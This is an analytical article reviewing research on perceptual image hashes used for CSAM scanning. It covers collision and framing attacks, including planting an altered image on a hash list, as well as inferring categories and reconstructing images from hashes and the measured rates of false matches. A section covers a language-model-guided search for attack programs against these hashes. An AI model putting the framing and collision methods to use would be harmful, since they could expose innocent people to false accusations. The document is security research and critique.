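The result for PDQ depends heavily on the threshold Prokos and colleagues chose. They compared 157 different photographs with one another and set thresholds just below the smallest distances they found, which gave 90 bits out of 256 for PDQ. Those photographs make only about 12,000 pairs, and a service with a list of 100,000 hashes makes more comparisons than that for a single upload. Jain and colleagues' estimates for WhatsApp also show that a threshold of 90 bits would cause far too many false alarms to be usable.

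A PDQ match at that threshold requires less agreement than Bhatia and Meng's mixtures achieved. A difference of 90 bits in 256 is a similarity of about 0.65, which a random PDQ hash would reach about once in 850,000 attempts. A random NeuralHash would match its target as closely as a typical mixture about once in a billion attempts. Prokos and colleagues counted their result as a match because the PDQ hashes only had to be close, whereas Bhatia and Meng did not count theirs because the NeuralHash hashes had to be equal. The PDQ attack also had to keep the starting picture recognisable, unlike the mixture search.

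With more time, the attack produced exact PDQ collisions for every tested picture, but only by adding a lot of visible noise. The PhotoDNA results are more worrying. In one published example, the hash distance fell from 6,162 to 342, far below the threshold of 1,800, and the picture looked only slightly worse. Deryck and colleagues have since produced exact PhotoDNA collisions with good image quality in minutes.

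Prokos and colleagues also tried altering the pixels directly with particle swarm optimisation, an evolutionary method that moves a group of candidate changes at random while steering them towards the best found so far. It succeeded on only one of the 30 pairs with PhotoDNA and 11 with PDQ, and its changes were several times larger than those of the main attack. This fits the idea that an evolutionary search works better on a small set of mixing weights than on hundreds of thousands of pixels. However, the two experiments used different algorithms and hashes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

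### Evolving the attack program

In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) evolved the programs that alter pictures, rather than the pictures themselves as Bhatia and Meng had done. They began with existing attack programs, used a language model to guide changes to them, and kept the versions that performed best. They tested the results on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash with 30 pairs of ImageNet pictures. As in the 2023 experiments, they aimed to bring one picture's hash within a set distance of another's.

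Each program's score combined its success rate, the number of hash queries it made, and how much it changed the picture, with lower scores being better. The best evolved programs scored only 8.1% lower than the best tuned starting program on PhotoDNA, but 34.0% lower on pHash, 38.3% lower on PDQ and 41.2% lower on NeuralHash.

The scores behind these percentages depend partly on the number of queries, so a program can improve its score without finding more matches. The 41.2% for NeuralHash therefore does not mean that the attack matched 41.2% of the targets or succeeded 41.2% more often. Krylov and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable to or better than those of earlier black-box attacks, and claim clearer reductions in the number of queries and the amount of visible change.

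The percentages are not a ranking of the hashes by security either. A small improvement on PhotoDNA could mean that PhotoDNA is hard to attack, or that the starting program was already so good that it left little to improve. The second explanation is at least as likely, given how well earlier attacks worked on PhotoDNA.

With client-side scanning, nobody can limit an attacker's queries, so making smaller changes to the picture matters more than using fewer queries. Prokos and colleagues had already shown that targeted attacks could work on PhotoDNA and PDQ, although Krylov and colleagues write that their own results reveal "previously unreported vulnerabilities". Their main new finding is that an automated process can make such attacks more efficient without any information about how the hash works. It comes from a preprint with only 30 pairs, so the exact percentages could change in a larger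 test.

### False accusations

The most obvious way to get an innocent person reported for possessing illegal images is to send them a harmless picture altered to match a hash on the list. The attacker needs a hash from the list to do this. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found exact collisions among unaltered pictures of faces, but a collision between two arbitrary photographs is not enough for this attack.

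Prokos and colleagues describe a second method that works in reverse. The attacker alters an illegal picture so that it has the hash of a harmless one, such as a popular meme or a political poster, and gets the altered picture added to the list. Everyone who then shares the harmless picture triggers a match. The attacker does not need to know what is already on the list, so keeping it secret does not prevent the attack. An attacker could use this method to frame one person or to suppress a particular picture.

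Apple's rule that two organisations in separate jurisdictions had to submit the same hash would have made it harder for one corrupt organisation to tamper with the list. It would have done less against an outsider who circulated the altered picture widely enough for both to find it, because their staff would see an illegal picture and have no obvious reason to reject it.

The threshold of about 30 matches guarded against a single planted picture, but Apple's one-in-a-trillion estimate covers only accidental matches. An attacker who can make one matching picture can probably make 30, though they would still have to get them all into the victim's photo library. With the second method, a popular set of harmless pictures could build up matches in many accounts without the attacker sending anything to their owners.

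Any picture that got this far would still have had to pass Apple's second hash check and human review. A reviewer should easily recognise a meme or a landscape as harmless, even in a small copy. Mistakes are more likely when the planted picture is legal but looks suspicious at low resolution.

Prokos and colleagues reject the argument that human review makes targeted collisions harmless because a reviewer can dismiss a false match before anyone informs the police. End-to-end encryption is meant to stop the company from seeing private pictures at all, so the owner has already lost privacy once a reviewer opens one. An attacker who receives the alerts, or has an accomplice who does, could also plant matches to find out who is sharing a certain picture. Prokos and colleagues cite the 2019 prosecution of Twitter employees accused of spying on critics of Saudi Arabia as evidence that insiders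 can be dangerous.

A mistaken report can also do lasting damage. According to Prokos and colleagues, companies often ban users they have reported, even when the police conclude that the match was false. Their paper cites a father whom Google flagged after he photographed his young son for a doctor. Nobody had manipulated a hash in that case, but it shows why a review must be able to clear the user as well as confirm the match.

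## What a hash reveals about the hidden image

The resemblance between Bhatia and Meng's mixtures and the hidden photographs suggests that a 96-bit code contains some information about the picture it was computed from. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to find out. They may want to guess the picture's category, such as church or dog, to confirm that a candidate picture they already have is the hidden one, or to reconstruct what the hidden picture looks like without a candidate.

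### Confirming a candidate

Confirmation is the easiest of these, and even a perfect perceptual hash allows it. If NeuralHash's codes were random, an unrelated picture's hash would match the hidden one's in at least 90 of the 96 bits about once in 8 × 10¹⁹ attempts, so a match that close would almost always mean a copy of the same picture.

Real codes are not random, and with some hashes a close match is weaker evidence. *MONET* (2026), which documents a large collection of captioned images, used a 64-bit pHash to find duplicates. Some groups of unrelated pictures had codes only one bit apart because their overall layouts were similar, and a hash this short records little else.

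Someone who checks an image against a list of hashes already has the image, but learning that it is on the list can reveal sensitive information. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) examined Take It Down, NCMEC's service for people who want platforms to remove sexual images of them from before they turned 18. The user's device computes a PDQ hash of the image and uploads only the hash. The service received about 89,000 hashes in 2023. A blackmailer who had such an image and obtained the list could find out whether the victim had reported it.

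### Guessing a category from a weighted sum

To guess a hidden image's category, Bhatia and Meng start with labelled pictures whose hashes they know. They look for weights that bring the weighted sum of these hashes as close as possible to the hidden image's hash. They then add up the weights for each label and choose the label with the largest total. They write the bits as −1 and 1 because a 0 would add nothing to the sum, whatever its weight.

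An invented example with six bits shows the idea. The plus and minus signs stand for 1 and −1.

| Picture | Hash | Squared distance from the hidden picture's hash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden picture | + + + + + + | 0 |
| Church A | + + + + + − | 4 |
| Church B | + + + + − + | 4 |
| Dog C | + − + − + − | 12 |
| Dog D | − + + − − + | 12 |

Half of A's hash plus half of B's is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), which is at a squared distance of 2 from the hidden hash. No other weighting of the four hashes gets closer. An equal mix of the two dogs, for example, is at a squared distance of 8. All the weight is on A and B, which are both churches, so the guess is "church".

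Because the hash is nearly linear, this weighted sum can be used to predict the hash of a blend of the pictures, with zeros where a bit could go either way. In a linear hash such as the four-pixel toy, each bit of a blend's hash matches the same bit in at least one of the originals' hashes. Under such a hash, a blend of churches A and B would have a plus in the first four positions, where A and B agree, and only the last two would be uncertain. If the prediction is close to the hidden hash, a blend of churches probably has features like those of the hidden picture.

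However, guessing a category may require less regularity, perhaps only that the features of similar subjects lie at slightly smaller angles to each other. Suppose the features of any two pictures are 80 degrees apart within a class and 90 degrees apart between classes. By Charikar's formula, the hidden picture's hash should agree with that of a labelled picture from its own class in about 53 of 96 bits, compared with 48 for other classes. A single comparison is unreliable because chance typically shifts the count by about five bits. Averaging over 50 labelled pictures from each class reduces this to about two bits, and the right class begins to stand out.

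A simple vote among the most similar labelled hashes might therefore work as well as the weighted sum, but Bhatia and Meng do not report a comparison. Their attack shows that the hash carries information about the class, not that the leak depends on how the hash behaves during a fade.

### A logarithm of negative numbers

The quantity that Bhatia and Meng minimise is

L = ‖p₁h₁ + … + p_k h_k − h*‖² − (p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k),

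where h* is the unknown hash, the h's are the known hashes and the p's are their weights. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and their absolute values add up to 1. The first term measures how badly the sum fits. For positive weights, the second term is the entropy, which is 0 when one picture has all the weight and highest when every picture has the same share. Including it favours explanations that use few pictures.

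But the second term is undefined for the negative weights that the paper allows, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Using absolute values throughout the term would fix this, but using them only inside the logarithm would not, because the formula would favour spreading negative weights over many pictures. Bhatia and Meng do not say how they handled this.

The error probably has little effect on the guesses, because the first term is much larger. One labelled hash with 64 correct bits out of 96 gives a misfit of 128. An equal mix of ten such hashes with independent errors reduces the misfit to about 51, while the entropy rises only from 0 to 2.3.

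The final count is also flawed because it adds up absolute weights, so a picture with a large negative weight counts in favour of its class. But a negative weight means the picture's hash improves the fit only after every bit is reversed, which is hardly evidence that the hidden picture belongs to that class.

The weighted sum can match the unknown hash exactly only if some labelled picture already has that hash or its exact opposite. With 500 weights and only 96 bits, many weightings can fit about equally well. This helps explain why Bhatia and Meng found the weights useful for guessing a class but unreliable for building a colliding picture. Different weightings can indicate the same class and still produce very different blends.

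### Ten classes and the effect of clutter

Bhatia and Meng used a labelled collection of 500 photographs, 50 from each of ImageNette's ten classes, to guess the classes of 1,000 other photographs, 100 per class, from their hashes. They found that the hashes leaked a significant amount of information. When they applied SHA-256 to the hashes, accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate expected from blind guessing.

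Accuracy also depended strongly on the class. Each class had only 100 targets, so the margin of error for a single class can reach about ten percentage points, and small differences between classes could be due to chance. Bhatia and Meng suggest that classes with clear subjects and little clutter leak more.

This is plausible because NeuralHash's 128 features describe the whole picture, with no separate set for the main subject. If a chainsaw lies on a crowded workbench, the features also reflect the bench and the other tools, which differ from one picture to the next. If this clutter increased the typical angle between the feature vectors of two chainsaw pictures from 80 to 85 degrees, the expected number of extra matching bits would fall from about five to fewer than three.

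A consistent background could make a class easier to guess from the hash. If most pictures of parachutes show a small shape against a plain sky, the sky may help identify the class more than the parachute does. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that the hash encodes the object itself.

### Training a classifier on hashes

The leak can also be shown without any weighted sum. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* trained neural networks to predict a picture's label from its 96 NeuralHash bits. One network chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of them very similar, such as different breeds of dog, and another chose among 85 broader categories.

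| | 1,000 classes | 85 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes for training and tuning | 732,000 | 83,300 |
| First guess correct | 4.34% | 8.76% |
| First guess correct by chance | 0.1% | 1.18% |
| Correct label among the top ten guesses | 17.75% | 38.59% |
| Same, by chance | 1% | 11.8% |

The first guess was correct about 43 times as often as chance with 1,000 classes and about seven times as often with 85 categories, but it was still wrong more than 90% of the time in both tests. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits of information. The top-ten result implies that a NeuralHash code carries, on average, at least half a bit of that, and a better classifier might extract more.

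Some classes were much easier to guess than others. The network correctly classified 52% of the pictures of websites and 36% of those of pandas. The paper calls these figures precision, but they are recall. Precision normally means how often a guess of "website" is right, which could be much lower if the network guessed "website" too often. With only 50 test pictures per class, the highest scores among the 1,000 classes will also partly reflect luck.

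The researchers worried less about a single uncertain guess than about a large set of hashes from one person. Suppose a classifier recognises 10% of beach photographs and wrongly labels 1% of other photographs as beaches. In a library of 1,000 pictures with no beaches, it would label about ten as beaches. If 200 of the pictures showed beaches, it would label about 28. No single label would be trustworthy, but the total would distinguish the second library from the first. As with Apple's estimate of false matches, runs of similar pictures would make the totals less reliable.

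Apple's protocol was designed to hide the hashes of photographs that did not match, so its server should not have been able to build such a profile. The risk is greater in systems that upload hashes openly.

Madden and colleagues report that Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai concluded in 2019 that PhotoDNA hashes resisted attempts to classify the original pictures. A failed classifier is weak evidence of privacy, because another model or more training data might succeed. Athalye has since recovered rough body shapes and faces from PhotoDNA hashes, and Deryck and colleagues have recovered rough shapes.

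### Reconstructing the picture

Madden and colleagues tried to reconstruct whole images from their PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hashes. They trained networks on pairs of hashes and images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CelebA (celebrities' faces) and STL-10 (varied photographs of animals and vehicles) to produce images of 64 by 64 pixels. They converted the STL-10 photographs to black and white because training on them was difficult. The table gives the average SSIM between the reconstructions and the originals. There is no published result for PDQ on MNIST.

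| Hash | Digits | Faces | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | – | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Madden and colleagues had some success reconstructing digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes. They judged that even the best reconstructed faces could not be matched to the real people. The networks recovered nothing meaningful for the varied photographs. Madden and colleagues concluded that the hashes protect privacy well enough in practice.

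Part of each score comes from what the CelebA pictures have in common rather than from the hash. Every picture has a face near the middle, so a network that ignored the hash and always drew an average face would still achieve some similarity. Madden and colleagues give no score for such an average picture, which makes it hard to tell how much the hashes contributed. They also trained their networks to minimise the squared error for each pixel. When many pictures fit the same hash, this training favours their average, which is usually blurry, so a sharper reconstruction might have been possible.

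Hawkes and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with faces from the same collection. They used only 1,000 faces to train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They ran it on a graphics card from 2015 and tested aHash, PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. The generated faces often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and the background sometimes resembled the original. They describe the results as striking and argue that services should protect hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves.

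Hawkes and colleagues measured success by hashing each reconstruction and its original and counting the matching bits. Unrelated pictures agree in about half their bits, yet they interpret a similarity of 50% as half of the image's features being correct. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes averaged only 54.8% similarity when compared using PDQ itself. Without knowing how similar the hashes of two different CelebA faces usually are, it is hard to say whether that is any better than producing an arbitrary face.

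The same figure suggests that the network used little of the information it had. It received the original's complete PDQ hash, but the hash of the picture it produced matched barely more of those bits than chance would. For NeuralHash, about 70 of 96 bits matched (72.6%), whereas Bhatia and Meng's mixtures typically matched 77. A method that used more of the information in the hash might recover more of the image.

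The two teams disagree partly about what counts as a leak. A reconstruction may show that someone has long dark hair without showing who they are. Steinebach's objection that a model may fill in details from its training photographs applies here too, so the sharper face isn't necessarily the more accurate one. A better test, which neither team reports, would be a line-up in which viewers see a reconstruction and try to pick out the original from several faces with similar hair and lighting.

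Take It Down's website told users that images "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values shared". The reconstructions give good reason to doubt such an absolute assurance, though they don't show that anyone can recover a recognisable photograph from a PDQ hash. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 and had received no reply by the time of their preprint.

### Why 96 bits need not identify a person

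An uncompressed image at NeuralHash's input size takes up about 3.1 million bits, 32,400 times as many as its hash. So, as with PhotoDNA, nobody can recover the exact original from the hash alone.

NeuralHash distinguishes pictures rather than people, so two photographs of the same woman, one on a beach and one in an office, should have different hashes. Much of the difference between them, such as the pose, lighting and background, has nothing to do with her identity. The hash may therefore not identify her, even though its 96 bits are more than enough to do so in principle (33 bits can give everyone on Earth a different number).

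Hashes for face retrieval are designed to encode identity instead, so photographs of the same person get similar codes. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on these hashes. The attacker could submit pictures and read their codes but had no access to the training photographs. The attack used other people's faces to estimate where the codes of people in the training set would cluster, then generated a face for each cluster. In a test with 100 celebrities and 64-bit codes, a separate face-recognition network identified the intended person in 79.6% of the generated images.

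Zhao and colleagues still scored 22.8% when they replaced the estimated clusters with random ones, so the 1% expected from blind guessing among 100 people is too low a baseline. Their method produced typical faces of people in the training set, not the particular photograph behind a given hash. The experiment shows that short codes can expose identities when training has grouped them by person, but it does not show that NeuralHash exposes them.

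Users of a scanning system cannot easily check what its hash encodes. Hawkes and colleagues point to research from 2023 showing that someone could secretly build facial recognition into a client-side scanning algorithm. Using a short hash would not rule out hidden facial recognition.

### Length and layout

Longer hashes can reveal more, partly because extra hyperplanes allow a more precise estimate of the angle between two feature vectors. Using 384 random planes instead of 96 would halve the uncertainty, making small differences between classes easier to detect. Madden and colleagues recommend shorter hashes to limit leakage, and in their experiment, the SSIM of the reconstructions rose with hash length.

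However, the three hashes differ in design as well as length. PhotoDNA's numbers appear to form a map of the edges in a picture, while PDQ records the picture's low-frequency patterns. NeuralHash mixes features of the whole image, and none of its bits corresponds to a fixed place. A neural network can learn to reconstruct a picture more easily from a map than from such a mixture.

aHash shows how much the design matters. It has only 64 bits, fewer than NeuralHash, but they are in effect a tiny black-and-white copy of the picture. Hawkes and colleagues judged the reconstructions from PhotoDNA the best, with those from aHash or PDQ next.

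Longer hashes do not always make an attack more accurate either. In Zhao and colleagues' test with 100 celebrities, accuracy rose from 40.0% with 16-bit codes to 64.4% with 32 bits and 79.6% with 64, then fell to 72.2% with 128. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of searching a larger and sparser set of codes. A rival attack they tested on the same hashes improved slightly, from 70.0% to 70.6%, over the same increase in length.

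## Collisions between unmodified photographs

The classification experiments suggest that pictures of the same kind have related hashes. If so, different pictures should match by accident more often than random codes would, and a large enough collection of photographs should contain such matches without any attacker.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for natural collisions by hashing the 202,599 celebrity photographs in CelebA with NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, which they treated as black boxes. They did not alter any picture to force a match. They also hashed blurred copies, since abusers may blur faces to hide their identity, and an equally large set of photographs without people. When two pictures had the same hash, the researchers judged by eye whether the pictures looked alike, and counted unclear cases as alike.

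### Twelve pairs of faces

An ideal 96-bit hash would produce its first collision after about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 280 trillion. This is far fewer than the 2⁹⁶ possible codes because each new picture can collide with any earlier one. Among the unblurred faces, NeuralHash produced its first collision between different-looking pictures after about 2¹⁶ pictures, or roughly 70,000. That whole set contained 12 such collisions, and the set without people contained none.

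The 202,599 photographs form about 20 billion pairs, so twelve collisions is a small number, but an ideal hash would have only about a 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸ chance of producing even one.

The absence of collisions in the other set is good evidence that pictures without people collide less often than faces do, but not that their codes behave like ideal 96-bit codes. Even if one pair in ten billion collided, a set of this size would have about a one-in-eight chance of containing no collisions.

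Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two colliding pairs from ImageNet before Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published what they describe as the first demonstration of exact natural collisions in NeuralHash. ImageNet contains more than a million pictures, mostly of animals and objects. If Roboflow's search covered a million pictures, one pair in 250 billion collided, a rate about 150 times lower than among the celebrity faces.

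NeuralHash also missed many pairs that should have matched. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 near-identical images in CelebA, but found only 1,559 legitimate collisions. They report that exact matching missed 64.7%, although their counts give 66.3%. Some of these images are separate photographs of the same person in a very similar pose, and missing those would matter less to a service that searches for known pictures.

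### Biased and correlated bits

In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 for half of all pictures, and knowing one bit does not help predict another. The toy hash with two features and four planes shows how both properties can fail for one kind of picture. Its bits record whether the first feature is positive, whether the second is positive, whether the first is more than twice the second, and whether the second is larger than the first.

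Suppose both features are always positive for faces. The first two bits are then always 1, which is an extreme bias. The last two can never both be 1, so they are correlated. The four planes allow eight codes, but faces can have only three: 1110, 1100 and 1101.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured the bias in NeuralHash's bits on 30,000 pictures from each set and counted how many of the 96 bits were 1 in less than 35% or more than 65% of the pictures. They then calculated when the first collision should occur if the bits were biased but independent. If bit i is 1 with probability pᵢ, two pictures agree on it with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², and the chance that they share the whole hash is the product of these probabilities over all 96 bits.

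| Pictures | Bits outside 35–65% | First collision expected from bias alone | First collision observed | Collisions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | 2^47.8 | none | 0 |
| Faces, not blurred | 30 | 2^43.5 | 2^16.1 | 12 |
| Whole picture lightly blurred | 39 | 2^41.1 | 2^15.2 | 12 |
| Only the face blurred | 49 | 2^38.9 | 2^16.1 | 6 |
| Whole picture moderately blurred | 51 | 2^37.5 | 2^12.6 | 126 |
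| Whole picture heavily blurred | 61 | 2^34.1 | 2^11.6 | 270 |

The range of 35% to 65% is too wide. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel derived it from the 96 bits of a single hash, but they averaged each bit over 30,000 pictures, where chance alone would rarely shift the result by even one percentage point. The bits for pictures without people could therefore be slightly biased and still fall within the range.

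Bias in the hash bits explains only a small part of the collisions. If it were the only cause, the first collision among unblurred faces would have come after about 2^43.5 pictures, over a hundred million times as many as it took. Bias also poorly predicts which pictures collide most. Blurring only the face reduced the number of collisions from 12 to 6, even though it made the bits more biased, which should have increased the number about 600 times.

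The rest must come from bits that depend on one another. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested this by measuring how often each pair of bits agreed. Among unblurred faces, 14% of bit pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.22% for pictures without people. This test does not fully separate dependence from bias, because two independent bits that are each 1 in 80% of pictures agree 68% of the time. The early collisions are stronger evidence of dependence.

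The newer version of NeuralHash on macOS also produced 12 collisions among unblurred faces. It produced far more collisions than the old version among blurred faces, with 90 instead of 6 when only the face was blurred and more than 1,000 instead of 270 under heavy blur.

### Working out the effective hash size

The effective hash size is the length of an ideal random hash that would collide as often as the real one. To calculate it for unblurred faces, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel excluded the 4,629 near-identical images, leaving N = 197,970. Of these, q = 24 (about 0.012%) shared a hash with a different-looking picture.

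Each picture had 197,969 others to collide with, so the chance that any given pair collides is approximately

(24 / 197,970) / 197,969 ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in 1.6 billion. An ideal n-bit hash gives two pictures the same code with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so n is the base-2 logarithm of 1.6 billion, which is about 30.6. The exact formula,

n = −log₂[1 − (1 − q/N)^(1/(N − 1))],

gives the same answer to one decimal place. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel print 30.7, a negligible difference. In an earlier preprint, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) had put the figure at 32 bits.

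For faces, NeuralHash's 96-bit hashes therefore collide by accident about as often as ideal 31-bit hashes would. The effective size is this small because a few pairs of faces are unusually close. Two typical faces still differ in far more than a few bits, so the other 65 bits have some use.

### From 200,000 images to 100 million

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used the effective size to estimate how many pictures would collide in larger collections. For unblurred faces, they project that 0.06% of pictures (about 600) would share a hash with a different-looking one in a collection of 1 million, 0.55% (about 55,000) in a collection of 10 million, and 5.46% (about 5.5 million) in a collection of 100 million. The share grows because each picture has more others to collide with.

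The formula fitted the number of collisions among moderately and heavily blurred faces. Unblurred faces produced too few collisions for a good test, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only 56 of the 96 bits, and the formula fitted again. But these checks cover collections of up to about 200,000 pictures. The projection to 100 million assumes that the additional pictures would resemble one another as much as CelebA's do. Twelve collisions are also a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be half or almost twice the measured rate.

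Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call these shares false-positive rates, which is misleading for a scanner because it compares each picture with a fixed list, not with every other picture in the collection. If the list held 100,000 hashes of similar face pictures, an effective size of 30.7 bits would give an innocent face photograph about a 1 in 17,000 chance of matching. Scanning more photographs would not raise that chance, but it would increase the total number of false matches.

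Apple found three false matches in its own test of 100 million photographs. At the CelebA rate of 1 in 17,000, it would have found almost 6,000. Apple may have used a list of a different size or another version of NeuralHash, and most of its photographs were presumably not close-up portraits, but the gap is so large that the CelebA rate is probably much too high for an ordinary photo library.

### PhotoDNA at two thresholds

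For PhotoDNA, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted two pictures as a match if the Euclidean distance between their hashes was within a threshold. They chose thresholds of 150 and 175 because earlier studies, including one by Steinebach, had recommended this range, reporting that it would prevent false matches and still detect more than 99% of copies. Microsoft has not disclosed which threshold or distance measure it uses.

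Two hashes at a distance of 150 typically differ by 12.5 in each of their 144 numbers, and two at a distance of 175 differ by 14.6. The table compares the results for unblurred faces with those for NeuralHash.

| | NeuralHash, exact match | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches found | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| Pictures hashed before the first | 70,000 | 131,000 | 25,000 |
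| Near-identical images missed | 64.7% | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Effective hash size | 30.7 bits | 34.2 bits | 29.2 bits |
| Projected share of pictures with a false match, 1 million | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.16% |
| Same, 10 million | 0.55% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| Same, 100 million | 5.46% | 0.51% | 16.1% |

Steinebach had found no false matches below a distance of 200, but the closest pair of different-looking faces in CelebA was 144 apart. The projections for a threshold of 150 depend entirely on this one pair, so they are very uncertain.

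With the threshold raised from 150 to 175, PhotoDNA found 294 more legitimate matches and 31 more false ones. The ratio is this favourable because CelebA contains thousands of near-identical images. Almost every upload to a real service is innocent, so a looser threshold there would add many more false matches for each illegal image it caught. Even at 175, PhotoDNA missed more than a sixth of the near-identical images.

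PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150 had fewer false matches and fewer misses than NeuralHash. At 175, it had more false matches than NeuralHash, even though its hash is 12 times as long. A longer hash does little to prevent accidental matches when the matching rule allows large differences.

### Why faces might collide

One plausible explanation is that faces occupy a narrow region of NeuralHash's feature space. CelebA's pictures are mostly frontal portraits with a similar layout, and the network's features represent the whole picture. If the feature vectors point in similar directions, most faces will fall on the same side of many hyperplanes, which biases the corresponding bits. The hashes will then tend to differ in few bits, because hyperplane bits roughly preserve the angles between feature vectors.

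The published figures suggest that the region is only slightly narrow on average. The bias in the bits implies that two unblurred faces agree in about 52 of 96 positions, compared with 48 for unrelated pictures. The average angle between two faces is therefore a little over 80 degrees instead of 90. If every pair were that far apart, collisions would be almost impossible.

A few much closer pairs would be enough, though. Two pictures whose features are 10 degrees apart have a 0.4% chance of sharing a hash, so 3,000 such pairs among the 20 billion would produce about 12 collisions. These pairs might be portraits of different people with the same pose, hairstyle and background. Blurring would bring more pairs close together by removing the details that distinguish them.

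This is still an interpretation, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did not test linearity or measure the angles between feature vectors. A network could give different faces similar feature vectors without responding linearly to a fade. PhotoDNA also gave close hashes to different faces, though it uses neither a neural network nor hyperplane bits. The more general cause may be that any hash designed to give similar images close hashes will also do so for similar portraits of different people.

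### Claimed and measured error rates

In 2023, the European Commission told the European Parliament and the Council that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to 2019 testimony by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA. He did not explain how he had arrived at it. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, objects in *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* that nobody has independently reviewed the technology.

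The same number was a target in 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid required a hash for detecting CSAM to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion and correctly classify at least 99% of illegal images. A test may have confirmed that PhotoDNA met the target exactly, but outsiders can't tell because no test method has been published.

How far PhotoDNA misses its claimed rate of one false match in 50 billion depends on what the 50 billion refers to. If it refers to comparisons between two hashes, the result at a threshold of 150 doesn't show that the claim is wrong, because there was only one false match in about 20 billion comparisons. At 175, the rate is about one in 600 million, roughly 80 times the claimed rate.

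The 2008 wording refers to images, however, and a scanner compares each image with a whole list. For a list of 100,000 similar face pictures, the measured rate at a threshold of 150 implies that about one innocent face photograph in 200,000 would match, some 250,000 times the claimed rate. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report an even larger gap, but they compare the claim with the share of pictures that collide within a whole collection, including their projections for 100 million pictures. PhotoDNA's failure to recognise 99% of near-identical images is clearer, at least for the pictures they tested.

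Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be less than one in a trillion. That figure relied on a threshold of about 30 matches, so individual collisions do not disprove it. Even at the rate of 1 in 17,000, someone would need around 500,000 face photographs to expect 30 false matches. The promise is more doubtful for a library full of similar pictures.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also cite Meta, which reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024. They consider this consistent with their estimates for PhotoDNA. But the mention of appeals suggests that Meta's figure is the share of flagged items that turned out to be innocent. If so, it measures something different from their estimates, and it would also exclude mistakes that nobody appealed.

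### How well celebrity faces represent the real material

Only a few authorised organisations can lawfully test a hash on real CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked such organisations for help, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper. They chose CelebA partly because CSAM often contains faces and partly because they could check the CelebA pictures by hand.

CelebA is much less varied than CSAM or people's own photographs. Its portraits are mostly frontal, with little background, and more than 70% show white people. The researchers accept that error rates on real CSAM may be somewhat lower. The results therefore show that accidental matches between faces are far more common than the hash length suggests, but they do not provide a reliable rate for any actual service.

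Match thresholds and human review also prevent many accidental matches from being reported to the police. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge this but, like Prokos and colleagues, object that the process can deprive innocent people of their privacy and access to their accounts.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results and was looking for solutions. This confirms the collisions, but not the projections to larger collections. Microsoft discussed the shortcomings with the researchers, who call the discussions constructive and say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use.

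### The European scanning proposal

These error rates have become part of the debate over the EU's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation. Until April 2028, temporary rules allow services to voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted, according to La Notizia's *Chat Control, oltre 400 esperti scrivono all'Ue*. In December 2026, The Brussels Times reported that 594 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning under the permanent regulation. They called perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and urged lawmakers to limit scanning to suspects identified by a judicial authority.

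Child-safety organisations had already answered similar criticism. Sexton (2026) is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove CSAM from the internet. In *Separating fact from fiction on the technology*, he argued that hash matching is a proven method and that human review and other safeguards compensate for its imperfections, and he called for robust redress for false positives. However, he introduces hash matching with SHA-256, and a PhotoDNA match is less certain than a SHA-256 match.

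The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* called some claims in an earlier letter from scientists erroneous or misleading. The centre cited more than ten years of using these tools to get millions of illegal images and videos removed. That is strong evidence that the tools find abuse material, but it doesn't show how often they flag innocent pictures. Hannah Swirsky, the Internet Watch Foundation's head of policy, had also told TechRadar's *Chat Control* reporter in July that the problem was too large to limit detection to individual suspects.

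## Cryptographic defences: hashing the hash and hiding the list

Searching for near-collisions and guessing categories both depend on seeing how close two hashes are, not just whether they are equal. Bhatia and Meng proposed removing this information by passing NeuralHash's 96 bits through SHA-256 and using the result as the hash. They call this SHA-at-the-end.

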